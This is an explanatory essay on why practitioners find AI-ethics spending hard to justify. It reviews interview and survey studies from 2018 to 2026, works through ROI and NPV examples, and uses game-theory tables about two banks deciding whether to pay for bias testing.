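# Why practitioners find spending on AI ethics hard to justify: the evidence from 2018 to 2026

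## What an ethics investment is and how organisations decide to pay for one

Responsible-AI work is the set of tasks meant to make an artificial intelligence system fair, safe, private, explainable and accountable. Companies use many names for it, including AI ethics, governance, and trust and safety. Practitioners are the people whose jobs shape these systems, including engineers, designers, lawyers and managers. An organisation makes an ethics investment when it spends money or staff time on responsible-AI work, or accepts a delay for it. Since 2018 researchers have asked practitioners what gets in the way, and practitioners have repeatedly answered that the work takes time and money they cannot justify, because nobody can show what it returns. Jessica Morley and colleagues described the problem this way in a 2021 survey about "pro-ethical design", their phrase for building ethical aims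 into a product's design decisions from the start.

Judging that complaint takes some knowledge of what the tasks involve, and of how companies decide to fund anything at all.

### The tasks and what they use up

A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications might test it for bias by comparing its mistakes across groups. For example, the test could compare the shares of women and men the model turned down among applicants who would have repaid. But the bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, and it may never have recorded their sex. Someone must then decide which kind of mistake matters most and what to do about a gap. Closing the gap can require new data or a retrained model, which may cost far more than the test.

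Documentation means writing down what a system can do, where it fails and which uses its makers intended. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists 20 such documents for applications and platform services since January 2026. Microsoft also reviews products before launch. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, plus more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses, meaning systems that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights.

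Sometimes the outcome is a delay. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. Its head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures*). The headline of AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) called it a cancellation, which is a large financial difference because a cancellation removes revenue that a delay only postpones. Two months later, Anthropic put off training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

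A company can also turn a customer away. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, to limit Beijing's military and intelligence use of its technology. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported an executive's estimate that this would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. By February 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was citing "several hundred million dollars in revenue", in a statement quoted by the Free Press Journal. Both figures come from the company and refer to revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, because Anthropic avoided the expense of serving those customers.

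These examples use different resources. Hiring outsiders takes cash. Over the year, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms on general AI risk and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and with eight firms and government institutes on dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. Staff time produces no invoice. More than 80 Microsoft employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the company's internal Responsible AI Standard, and its workshops on the risks of AI agents drew more than 3,000 engineers. If each engineer spent half a day there, the workshops took about seven working years, covered by salaries the company was already paying. Delay means that sales come later or go to a competitor.

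Opportunity cost is the value of what the same people and money would have produced in their next best use. It is another way of valuing the time and cash already counted, so adding it to them counts the same loss twice. Suppose two engineers spend a month on a bias test, for which they are paid $30,000 in total, when they could have finished a feature worth $80,000. The test then cost the company $80,000. A manager who calls the work expensive may mean either figure.

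An ethics investment can also make the product less useful. While testing an image generator, Microsoft's staff found that it sometimes added children to scenes when the user had not asked for any. They made the child-safety filter more sensitive, but it then blocked some harmless pictures too, so some users' innocent requests failed. Microsoft judged the trade-off worth making.

### How a team gets money and people

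Inside a company, tasks compete for a place on a team's roadmap, the list of what it will build over the coming months. Managers judge the team by targets such as sign-ups or revenue, so a task that doesn't help meet a target tends to be postponed. Bigger jobs also need headcount, meaning permission to fill a post, and a sponsor, a senior person who will defend the work when someone else wants the money. At Microsoft, a council led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets quarterly to oversee the responsible-AI programme. A junior engineer at a small firm who wants two weeks for a bias test may have no sponsor.

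A business case is the argument a team makes for funding. Maranhao (2002), in *Show them the money!*, told project managers that finance chiefs want to know how much cash a project will cost, how much it will make, and how soon. He sorted benefits into added revenue, lower costs, avoided future costs and business flexibility. His example was a pharmaceutical firm's $22 million upgrade of its office software, where phrases like "improved customer service" were not enough to win approval. The project's leaders asked each department how many hours it lost to reformatting documents (at least two a week per person in human resources) and priced those hours at the cost of employing the staff. The firm approved the project. Maranhao warned that when budgets tighten, executives cancel or slow down projects with vaguely defined benefits.

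Two calculations dominate these cases. Return on investment, or ROI, is a ratio, and HBR's *Calculate ROI* gives the usual form:

ROI = (total benefit − total cost) ÷ total cost

Net present value, or NPV, is an amount of money. It rests on the idea that a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could be earning something in the meantime. For a cost C paid now and gains B₁, B₂ and so on at the end of each year, with a yearly discount rate r:

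NPV = B₁ ÷ (1 + r) + B₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … − C

The discount rate, r, represents what the company could earn by investing the money elsewhere, so it accounts for opportunity cost. A positive NPV favours the project. OpenStax's *Use Discounted Cash Flow Models to Make Capital Investment Decisions* cautions that a project with a negative NPV may still make a profit, but earns less than the rate the company requires.

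Suppose an online shop wants a button that lets customers repeat an old order. It costs $100,000 to build and should bring in $50,000 of extra profit a year for three years. The ROI is (150,000 − 100,000) ÷ 100,000, or 50%. At a discount rate of 10%, the three years' profits are worth about $45,500, $41,300 and $37,600 today, so the NPV is about $24,300 and the shop should build the button. If the whole $150,000 arrived at the end of year five instead, the ROI would still be 50%, but the NPV would fall to about −$6,900.

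ROI figures also vary with the formula used. Maranhao divides the total benefit by the investment without first subtracting the cost, which gives the same button an ROI of 150%. An ROI figure is hard to interpret unless its author states the formula, especially for broader versions such as the Holistic Return on Ethics, a 2023 framework that adds reputational and capability returns to the financial ones.

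The expected benefit is always somebody's estimate. In Workfront, a project-management program, the project's owner types it in by hand, according to Adobe's *Calculate Return On Investment (ROI)*. Relying on an estimate does little harm in the case of the reorder button, because the shop can show the button to a random half of its customers, compare their orders with everyone else's, and replace the estimate with a measurement within weeks.

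### Why the same sum is hard for ethics work

The bank's bias test costs $100,000, the same as the button. Its financial benefit is the expected loss it prevents, which is the fall in the probability of a scandal or lawsuit multiplied by what that event would cost. If the event would cost the bank $2 million and the test cuts its probability from 10% to 4%, the expected benefit is $120,000 and the ROI is 20%. If the test cuts the probability only to 6%, the benefit is $80,000 and the ROI is −20%. The project looks worth its cost in the first case but not in the second, and the bank has no good way of finding out which figure is right. Nine launches in ten would have passed without trouble even without the test. By the usual statistical conventions, the bank would need roughly 280 launches with the test and another 280 without it to have a good chance of detecting even the larger drop.

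When an ethics investment prevents a problem, there is little visible sign that it worked. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe how organisations learn to neglect prevention. Time spent on maintenance or better methods lowers output at once and raises it only later, after a few months for simple processes and several years for complex ones such as product development. Skipping that work raises output at first, and because nothing breaks for a while, managers conclude that putting pressure on staff works. When something does break, the company rewards the people who fix it and over time promotes them into senior management. The argument rests on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors and chemicals, and it applies only partly to AI. A car plant can check whether a change worked by comparing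 defect counts before and after, but a bank trying to prevent one rare scandal has almost no data for such a comparison.

A benefit is also worth less the later it comes. If the $2 million loss would have come three years after launch, the $120,000 benefit is worth about $90,200 today, and a test with an ROI of 20% has an NPV of about −$9,800. Long forecasts are also the least reliable part of any such calculation. *A First Encounter with Capital-Budgeting Rules*, a chapter of Ivo Welch's corporate finance textbook, shows that a 10% error in a one-year project's expected payoff changes its estimated value by 10%, while a 10% error in the discount rate changes it by about 1%. Welch compares forecasting cash flows 30 years ahead to voodoo. A loan model doesn't need such a long forecast, but the payoff from a bias test is a guess even in the first year.

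The test may also benefit people outside the bank. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses may lose a house or pay more to borrow elsewhere, while the bank loses the interest she would have paid. Economists call a harm or benefit to people outside the organisation an externality, and it stays out of the organisation's accounts unless a court, a regulator, a newspaper or departing customers put it there. The bank can therefore calculate its own costs and benefits correctly, reject the test and leave the public worse off.

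Credit is hard to divide between teams even when everyone agrees that the work helped. Microsoft protected its image generators in layers: staff filtered the training data, added classifiers to screen requests and pictures, tightened thresholds for images of children, and put further checks in the products that use the models. If no abusive picture ever reaches the public, the company still has to decide which team earned next year's headcount. Microsoft's testers measured part of the answer by running one model with its outer safeguards off and then on, which shows how many bad images those safeguards stop. But the test can't determine how much money stopping those images is worth or how to divide that amount between teams, so both require further assumptions.

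### Three claims that need different evidence

"We couldn't justify the cost" can mean that the work is costly, that its return is low, or that nobody can measure its return. People easily confuse these claims. The reorder button, for example, is costly but has a good return. Being unable to measure the return on a bias test doesn't show that the return is low.

Logged hours, invoices and launch dates would provide evidence that ethics work is costly, ideally alongside the same records from similar projects that skipped it. Interviews are weaker evidence of the amount, but they show how the person who controls the roadmap sees the cost. A published policy is poor evidence of any spending, because organisations often leave a gap between stated policy and daily work (decoupling), and some publicise commitments that change little in the product (ethics washing).

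To show that ethics spending has a low return, a researcher must measure the gains as well as the costs, and compare organisations that spent the money with ones that did not. Without that comparison, the return can look too high or too low. Rich companies can afford ethics teams, so a correlation between ethics spending and profit may only show that profits fund the spending. Companies also hire ethics teams after a scandal, which would make the teams' work look useless. The researcher must also say whose return is low, since spending that returns little to a bank may greatly benefit its applicants.

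The claim that the return cannot be measured is the hardest to establish, because a missing figure may only mean that nobody tried to measure it. Successful fire prevention is also invisible, yet insurers routinely price fire risk because they hold records on a great many buildings. A serious attempt at measurement that failed would be convincing evidence. For example, competent analysts might use the same records and disagree on whether the return is positive or negative, or a calculation might show that no company could ever launch enough comparable systems to detect the effect. Even then, a finance chief could approve the spending without knowing the exact return if the lowest defensible estimate of the benefit exceeded the cost.

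## The first interview studies, 2018 to 2020: ethics work without time, targets or credit

The earliest evidence on these claims comes from interviews that were mainly about the guidance and tools practitioners needed. By 2019 governments, companies and other bodies had published dozens of sets of AI principles. Anna Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 of them in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The sets largely shared values such as fairness, transparency and privacy, but they rarely defined responsibility and differed on who should bear it. Some named developers or designers, and others named whole institutions or "industry".

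Many researchers concluded that practitioners didn't know how to put such abstract principles into practice. They responded by developing software for detecting bias, and several organisations produced ethics checklists. If an engineer releases an untested loan model because she doesn't know which test to run, the remedy is fairly cheap, since someone can write the test once and give it away. But interviews suggested that such an engineer might know about the test and still have no time to run it.

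### From missing tools to missing incentives

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies. They first spoke to six product managers for half an hour each, then to 29 practitioners for 40 to 60 minutes each about times when a team had found its product treating some groups unfairly. They asked people what they would have asked an all-knowing oracle, to learn about needs that no existing tool could meet. They also surveyed another 267 people anonymously.

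Much of what people wanted was technical. For example, 71% said tools for predicting how a fairness fix might harm users' experience would be at least "very" useful. Answers like this are weak evidence that a lack of tools was the main obstacle, because respondents can call a tool useful without giving anything up. The survey's question about priorities is more informative. Only 21% said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all". Most interviewees said their organisations did not generally reward fairness work, and they often did it on their own time.

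Lack of time also limited what teams could do with the methods they had. A few had tried to check for bias using demographic data about whole regions or organisations, because they had none about individuals. All of them soon gave up, citing limited time and resources. Others waited for complaints, and one engineer said a team would learn of a fairness problem "if someone raises hell online".

Of about 70 survey respondents asked whether their team had fairness metrics or targets, only about 16 said this was a very accurate description. Interviewees wanted such metrics partly to convince colleagues that a problem existed. A fairness metric can show how unequal a model's errors are, but not what the company would gain by fixing them. Holstein and colleagues suggested that it might still help teams get time for fairness work in a company that relies on metrics.

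Another early study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), reported that developers usually treated responsibility as a matter of finance, customer relations or law. Academic debate about AI ethics seemed not to have reached them. This fits either explanation, since they may not have heard of the debate or may have had no reason to act on it.

### Why advocates could not get the time

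By then, some companies had put particular people in charge of ethics. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, called them "ethics owners" because companies commonly say that someone "owns" a project. The researchers interviewed 17 people from companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California, and also attended ethics owners' meetings. Fifteen of the 17 were team leaders or senior staff with some formal responsibility for ethics.

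Even ethics owners struggled to change what their colleagues worked on. At nearly every meeting the researchers attended, ethics owners discussed how hard it was to get any measure of ethics into annual staff reviews. One explained that tech companies reward employees for revenue, launches and user engagement such as clicks. So although ethics owners could run workshops and review products, engineers' promotions depended on other results.

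Another interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". If so, its return is avoided losses, which are hard to estimate for the same reasons as the benefit of the bank's bias test. Others worried about competition, and an executive feared that a company would be at a disadvantage if it followed rules its rivals ignored. A senior research leader warned that staff would skip any ethics process they saw as a useless obstacle, because they were not required to follow it. Companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so an ethics owner has few successes at other companies to cite when asking for money.

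In a follow-up report, *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf (2020) argued that the difficulty arises because technology companies are good at solutions that scale, while ethical harms depend on specific contexts. A company can spread the cost of one piece of software over millions of users, but it may have to pay to redesign a bias test for loans before using it for job applications.

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, mostly people who build products. They began with 14 interviews. In workshops, participants then marked which items on a draft fairness checklist would be easy or difficult for their teams, and commented on storyboards showing how a team might use the checklist.

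The project aimed to design a better tool, but its participants kept talking about how their organisations worked. People checked for fairness when an enthusiastic colleague spotted a problem, or when the right people happened to sit near each other. "I get paid to go fast," said one participant, whose competitors were releasing products every week. Another had heard senior staff tell a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, and said this was easy for a senior person to say.

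One participant said that fairness work would not move the "top-line metrics" the team had been improving for years, and that it was hard to prove the work helped users. The first objection is a prediction of low return, at least by the company's measures, and the second is a measurement problem.

Participants thought a checklist could help if the company made it part of its official process, because teams dropped unofficial tasks first when time ran short. Some had seen this with accessibility, the work of making software usable by disabled people. Teams had once released products despite accessibility problems, but later delayed releases until they had fixed them. Participants also feared that teams would tick the boxes without thinking, or game any numerical threshold. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) cites Madaio and colleagues, among others, for the warning that practitioners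 may not use tools that clash with their workflows and their organisation's incentives.

### Responsibility without a budget

A bias test also needs someone with both a reason to request it and the authority to pay for it. In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities, about who was responsible for the ethics of AI systems. The practitioners accepted some responsibility themselves and assigned the rest to lawmakers, employers, clients, users and the machines.

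Orr and Davis used "clients" to mean anyone who commissions a system without building it, including a company's own executives. Clients controlled the money and set the goals, often without understanding the technical choices. Practitioners, who did understand them, had to work within those goals. One said that data scientists typically received instructions to maximise profit, sign-ups or clicks, with no moral framework. Another in the private sector said accountability never came up in discussions with clients. A practitioner who sees the need for a bias test therefore needs authorisation from a client who doesn't know to ask for one. An academic described settling for a quick improvement to a system because there was only an afternoon to spend on it.

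The law was an exception. One practitioner argued that regulation lets a chief executive adopt an ethical practice without having to defend it to shareholders. A legal duty can therefore replace the business case that a voluntary principle still needs. A public-sector practitioner said organisations first ask whether something is legal, and called the question of whether it is ethical "nice to think about".

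In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), developers still had difficulty saying who was responsible for AI's effects on society. One thought responsibility had become diffuse because AI systems are "bits on bits on bits on bits".

### Eleven volunteers among 26 practitioners

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, looked most closely at how organisations treated the people who did ethics work. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations: 21 in the United States, two in Britain, and one each in Australia, Denmark and Japan. Their jobs ranged from engineering and product management to law, policy and human resources. The study left out people who did only research, to focus on those whose work directly affected AI products.

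Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers asked what the business case for the work had been, what the company's pay and appraisal system was meant to encourage, and what it encouraged in practice. They recorded 11 of the interviews, took notes during the others, and grouped the comments into themes.

Eleven of the 26 interviewees did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, while the other 15 had official roles. Fourteen worked on their initiatives alone. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models planned for release. Some of those volunteers had risked their careers to do it.

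Most interviewees said one of their biggest challenges was the lack of metrics that captured the effect of ethics work. Their employers most commonly judged them on work that brought in revenue. Practitioners in product teams often had to describe their contribution in terms of clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave). Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none. For example, a filter that removes abusive posts might reduce the time people spend on a site, and a manager who looked only at that figure would call the filter a failure. Short development cycles added to the problem by favouring goals that a team could measure quickly. Some practitioners still argued that fixing a problem costs much less before launch than after.

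The lack of metrics affected rewards. One interviewee said that many volunteers struggled to present the work in their performance evaluations. Companies also gave qualitative work low priority because engineering teams often lacked the skills for it. Some companies rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not the problem needed one. A few interviewees described stress related to the work, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, though Rakova and colleagues do not say why.

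Practitioners were also unsure whose job ethics work was. One recalled colleagues asking this when someone raised algorithmic fairness. Several thought their concerns were heard only because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had noticed ethical problems but found it hard to get managers and the team to talk to each other. Leaders mostly acted in response to bad publicity or legal pressure, so some practitioners asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

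When the researchers asked about an ideal future, interviewees wanted product teams' performance targets to include responsible-AI work, and appraisals to credit qualitative work. Most imagined companies requiring a review before releasing any new feature. One suggested a dedicated operations role to keep assessing systems after launch. Interviewees also wanted better tools, but as part of a company-wide review process, along with people to summarise research so that product managers didn't have to read many papers.

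A few organisations had already started to evaluate AI risks with their own metrics, or to reward staff for educating colleagues. The researchers also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed a fictional AI company with the usual problems. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto a system. A veto would let someone stop a harmful product without first proving that stopping it makes financial sense. The researchers did not test whether companies that adopted these ideas got better results.

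### From a launch target to an engineer's evenings

Together, the studies suggest how a company can come to rely on volunteers without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the bank tells its loan-model team to launch four updates this year and raise the model's overall accuracy. The team's manager fills the roadmap with tasks that serve those targets. A bias test would delay a launch, and even a successful fix would add little to overall accuracy. If the model is right about 80% of applicants in a group that makes up one applicant in twenty, and about 90% of other applicants, closing the gap raises overall accuracy from 89.5% to 90%. The manager can probably gain that half a point with less work elsewhere, and so leaves the test off the roadmap.

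No rule requires the test and no job description mentions it, so nobody has to answer for leaving it out. An engineer who is worried about the model can argue for more time, and risk a reputation for slowing her colleagues down, or she can do the work herself. If she spends five hours a week on it for 48 weeks, those 240 hours are worth about $22,500, using the earlier example's figure of $15,000 a month for an engineer at the bank. At her annual review, her manager compares her launches with those of colleagues who spent the same hours on launches, so she has a good reason to stop doing the work the next year.

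The bank benefits from her bias test, but its records show no cost for it. She either does the work in her free time or does it in office hours, when the bank pays for it but records the time as work on model updates. Rakova and colleagues counted people who volunteered outside their official job, which could mean either, while many of Holstein's interviewees described using their own time. A later proposal to pay someone for the same test then looks like $22,500 of new spending for no new benefit, which makes it harder to approve. Anyone who calculated the return from those records would also leave out most of the cost and overstate the return.

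The interview studies are good evidence that companies' reward systems overlooked ethics work, and they show that practitioners felt it took up their time and sometimes hurt their career prospects. They contain almost no evidence that its return was low. None of the researchers measured costs or financial gains, so the interviews can't rule out that companies left bias tests out of their targets because the tests weren't worth the money. But a company with no measure of the benefit can't have based its decision on one. The studies also don't show that the return was impossible to measure, because interviewees described missing metrics far more often than serious but failed attempts to calculate a return.

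### Who took part

The five main studies involved 147 practitioners, assuming nobody took part twice and not counting Holstein's survey or Rakova's conference workshop. Where the researchers reported locations, most participants were in the United States or Australia. Several research teams found participants by asking contacts to pass on invitations, which tends to attract people who already care about the subject. Holstein and colleagues also approached teams whose products had been in the news for bias, and warned that their interviewees might be unusually motivated.

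For this reason, Rakova's 11 out of 26 probably far overstates the share of AI practitioners who do unpaid ethics work, since many do no ethics work at all. The selection weakens the finding about incentives less. If committed people at large companies couldn't get time for the work, colleagues who cared less were unlikely to ask for it. But Holstein, Madaio and Rakova list no interviewees from finance departments, so the explanation of why companies didn't fund the work comes mainly from people who wanted the funding.

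The studies also describe an early stage of ethics work in companies. Marketplace's *Tech companies should make it someone's job to think about ethics*, an interview with Emanuel Moss, reported that companies were increasingly creating dedicated ethics positions, though Moss said ethics could be hard to measure. These positions have since become more common, despite later cuts to some teams. With a dedicated position, the company pays for work that volunteers used to take on, and a manager has to defend the spending.

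## The 2021 survey that stated the problem

Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Operationalising AI ethics* that practitioners had trouble justifying the "additional time and resource costs" of pro-ethical design, especially without a clear return on investment. Later papers quote this sentence, and the Holistic Return on Ethics team cited it as a reason for building its framework.

The study grew out of *From What to How* (2019), in which Morley and three of the same co-authors sorted publicly available tools by ethical principle and stage of development, and judged most of them too hard to use. In that earlier work, they had assumed that practitioners knew about the ethical risks of AI, cared about them and were trying to respond. To check this assumption, they asked practitioners in the new study what they understood, what motivated them, what got in their way and what help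 they wanted.

### Fifty-four responses and six conversations

The researchers shared a survey link on social media and mailing lists and relied on people to pass it on, a method called snowball sampling. They received 54 responses. They also chose six UK-based people from start-ups, large technology companies and the public sector, and interviewed each by video for 20 to 60 minutes. They took notes but made no recordings, so nobody can check what an interviewee said.

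The paper's figures for its survey sample are inconsistent. It lists 15 respondents from start-ups, 6 from small and medium-sized firms, 9 from large corporations and 10 from mainly public-sector organisations. These total 40, and the paper does not account for the other 14 of its 54 respondents. It later gives the start-up share as 36%, but 15 is 28% of 54 and 38% of 40.

Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre that supports start-ups, funded Morley's work on the paper and employed three of the other authors. It had also developed an ethics framework that the paper discusses at length. The team therefore had some interest in finding demand for ethics tools, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the cost of using them.

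Most of the results appear as percentages. Converted to people, the main ones are:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI ethically is very important | 91% | 49 of 54 |
| It improves social impact | 46% | 25 of 54 |
| It improves consumer trust | 43% | 23 of 54 |
| It costs extra | 31% | 17 of 54 |
| Everyone involved in an AI system should be responsible for its ethics | 24% | 13 of 54 |
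| The executive team should be responsible | 13% | 7 of 54 |
| I have used external ethical audits | 6% | 3 of 54 |
| *Among the 17 who named extra cost:* it improves consumer trust | 82% | 14 of 17 |
| *Among the 17 who named extra cost:* it improves customer loyalty | 59% | 10 of 17 |

The 91% is the least informative of these figures, because respondents can call ethics important without committing to anything. Morley and colleagues also warned that some participants may have misunderstood the questions and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. By comparison, only 21% of Holstein's respondents said their teams gave fairness a high priority. The two surveys differed in their questions and participants, but the gap is about what one would expect between what people call important and what their teams prioritize.

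### Seventeen people who named extra cost

Extra cost is the most common choice in the paper's chart of disadvantages, selected by 17 of the 54 respondents. The other options include slower innovation, drained resources and weaker competitiveness, but none concerns the difficulty of justifying a cost or the lack of a visible return. The survey therefore shows how many respondents thought ethical design costs more, but the paper doesn't report how many had tried and failed to justify that cost. The famous sentence's claim about this difficulty is based on what participants said in their own words, particularly in six unrecorded interviews.

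If the 54 respondents were a random sample of practitioners, the true share who see extra cost as a disadvantage would probably lie between about 21% and 45% (a 95% confidence interval). This range is too narrow for a snowball sample because the formula assumes independent responses, whereas people pass surveys to colleagues and friends, who tend to work in similar places and hold similar views. If the 54 responses held only as much information as 27 independent ones, the range would widen to about 17% to 50%.

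No formula can correct for differences between the people who received the survey link and those who didn't. People who follow AI ethics mailing lists may see more value in the work than a typical engineer does, which would make the 31% too low. They may also have asked for money and failed to get it more often, which would make it too high. If the 14 missing people gave up on the survey before the question about disadvantages, the right figure is 17 of 40, or 43%.

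Of the 17 who named extra cost, 14 (82%) also thought that paying it improved consumer trust and satisfaction, and 10 thought it improved loyalty. The numbers are so small that one changed answer would move the 82% by about six percentage points, but they still count against reading the survey as evidence of a low return. The respondents lacked a way to turn trust into a figure for the budget. Morley and colleagues thought that trust should eventually lead to profit, which would make the spending easier to defend, but they had no sales data to test this.

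### Time, responsibility and audits

Fewer than two-thirds of respondents, or at most 35 people, felt they had enough time to think through the ethical implications of their decisions. That may still have been a majority, so the survey gives a milder picture than the earlier interviews with people whose employers paid them to work fast. Similarly, fewer than two-thirds knew whom to approach with a concern, or believed that anyone would listen.

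Only seven respondents thought the executive team should be responsible for ethical design. Thirteen assigned that responsibility to everyone who designs, develops or deploys the system, a group that would include many people with no say over the budget, like those Orr and Davis interviewed.

Survey respondents said they felt fairly comfortable raising ethical concerns, but interviewees said the opposite and described a risk of retaliation and burnout. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. The contradiction may come from the sample or the method, since interviews give people room to describe what happened to a colleague. Half of the survey respondents (27) said they would leave their job over significant ethical concerns. If even a few did, the company would have to pay to replace them, and avoiding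 that expense is one of the easier benefits of ethical design to price.

Three people had used external ethical audits. Morley and colleagues suggested that audits were rare because the idea was new and auditors had no agreed standard to check against. Start-ups also often lack the resources for them. The scarcity of audits makes any return on ethics spending harder to establish, since customers who can't tell which company tests its models have no reason to pay more to the one that does.

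Respondents did want better resources. Seven had used ethical design specifications, for example, and 15 said they would find them useful. But one interviewee complained that ethics felt like "something else to do" on top of normal work. Morley and colleagues therefore proposed putting ethical questions into the project-planning software that teams already use. This would lower the cost of ethics work without requiring anyone to calculate its return.

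### Why data protection got money

Morley and colleagues concluded that the law "currently seems to provide the only justification" for spending extra on ethical design. Data-protection rules were meant to prevent a defined harm, and companies had to follow them, so nobody had to make a business case for compliance. Companies might also gain a better reputation by giving people more control over their data. Vaguer principles about doing good, such as solidarity, came with neither a legal duty nor an obvious reward.

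A legal duty changes the bank's calculation. If a regulator banned loan models that had not passed a bias test, the bank would no longer need to guess how much the test reduces the chance of a scandal. It would compare the test's $100,000 cost with the profit from automated lending, which its accountants already know. A law enforced through fines leaves more guesswork, because the bank must estimate how likely it is to break the law and to be fined for it, although the maximum fine is published.

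The survey supports this explanation only indirectly, because it asked which principles companies claimed to follow, not how much they spent. Respondents named privacy and security most often, 22 times each, and autonomy and solidarity four times each. But privacy is easier to define than solidarity, and companies had been working on it for longer, so it might have ranked first even without a law.

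Other research makes the legal explanation more plausible. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found four surveys that compared how practitioners ranked ethical principles. Privacy came first in all four, and the researchers linked this to the strength of existing privacy regulation. The practitioner interviewed by Orr and Davis described the same mechanism when saying that regulation spares a chief executive from defending ethics to shareholders.

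Fifty-four responses and six interviews are too few to support the word "only". In *Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Berente and colleagues (2025) heard managers justify such spending by citing compliance, but also risk management, market value and a wish to do the right thing.

Morley and colleagues did not want companies to wait for legislation. New laws take years, and a product that complies with all of them can still be hard to defend. They argued that the law establishes what practitioners could do, but not what they should do. Several interviewees nevertheless wanted enforceable standards, provided these were specific enough to act on. Several also suggested compulsory insurance against ethical harms, and one thought companies should need it to operate. If testing its models lowered a bank's premium, the bank would finally have a figure for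 part of the return on testing. The insurer would at first have the same shortage of data as the bank, but it could pool records from many banks.

### Can one company pay alone?

Morley and colleagues also argued that voluntary principles fail because, in a competitive market, "no actor can afford to bear such extra costs individually". They cited no data for this, and their survey couldn't have tested it. Respondents could choose weaker competitiveness as a disadvantage, but that would only show their opinion about what would happen.

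The argument is older than the survey. *From What to How* had warned that a fully ethical approach might put a "first mover" at a disadvantage. Participants in the workshops described in *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020), a study of a card-based tool for discussing the ethics of technology, worried that a rival could undercut them by not spending on ethics.

Whether the argument holds depends on who receives the benefit. Two hypothetical banks, A and B, compete for the same borrowers, and each decides whether to pay for thorough bias testing. The figures below are invented yearly profits in millions of dollars.

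In the first case, the public gets the whole benefit, through fairer decisions for applicants. Testing costs a bank 2, and if only one bank tests, it also loses 1 in business to its cheaper rival.

| | Bank B pays | Bank B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A pays** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 7, B earns 11 |
| **Bank A does not pay** | A earns 11, B earns 7 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

If B pays, A earns 11 by refusing and 8 by paying. If B refuses, A earns 10 by refusing and 7 by paying. A earns 3 more by refusing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so neither pays. Each bank then earns 10, compared with 8 if both paid, so they would reject a joint agreement to test even if each fully trusted the other to keep it.

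A binding rule would lower each bank's profit from 10 to 8. The banks would probably lobby against it, and from their own point of view they would be right. The rule is still worth having if applicants gain more than the banks' combined loss of 4 plus the cost of enforcement. Neither bank's ROI calculation would show this, because the applicants' gain is an externality.

In the second case, the banks benefit from shared trust. When both test their models, more people believe that automated lending is fair and apply for loans.

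| | Bank B pays | Bank B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A pays** | A earns 11, B earns 11 | A earns 7, B earns 12 |
| **Bank A does not pay** | A earns 12, B earns 7 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

Each bank still earns more by refusing, whatever the other does. It earns 12 rather than 11 if its rival pays for testing, and 10 rather than 7 if its rival doesn't. So both refuse and earn 10, although they would each earn 11 if both paid. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A binding rule here would raise each bank's profit by 1, so the banks themselves have a reason to ask for one. A finance chief who looked only at their own bank's decision would be right to report that testing loses money, even though an industry body that looked at both banks would find, also correctly, that testing raises profits.

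The rule has to be enforced. A bank that secretly skipped the test while its rival obeyed would gain 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the regulator caught one offender in ten, the fine needed to deter this would have to exceed 30 (three years' normal profit) in the first case and 10 in the second.

In the second case the banks might also keep testing without a law, because they compete in the same market every year. A bank that stopped testing would gain 1 this year, but its rival would then stop too, and both would earn 10 instead of 11 every year after that. At a discount rate of 10%, losing 1 a year forever is equivalent to losing 10 today, so the bank would lose more than it gained. But this works only if each bank can see whether the other is still testing. Three of the 54 respondents used external audits, so most companies in 2021 probably couldn't tell whether their rivals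 were testing.

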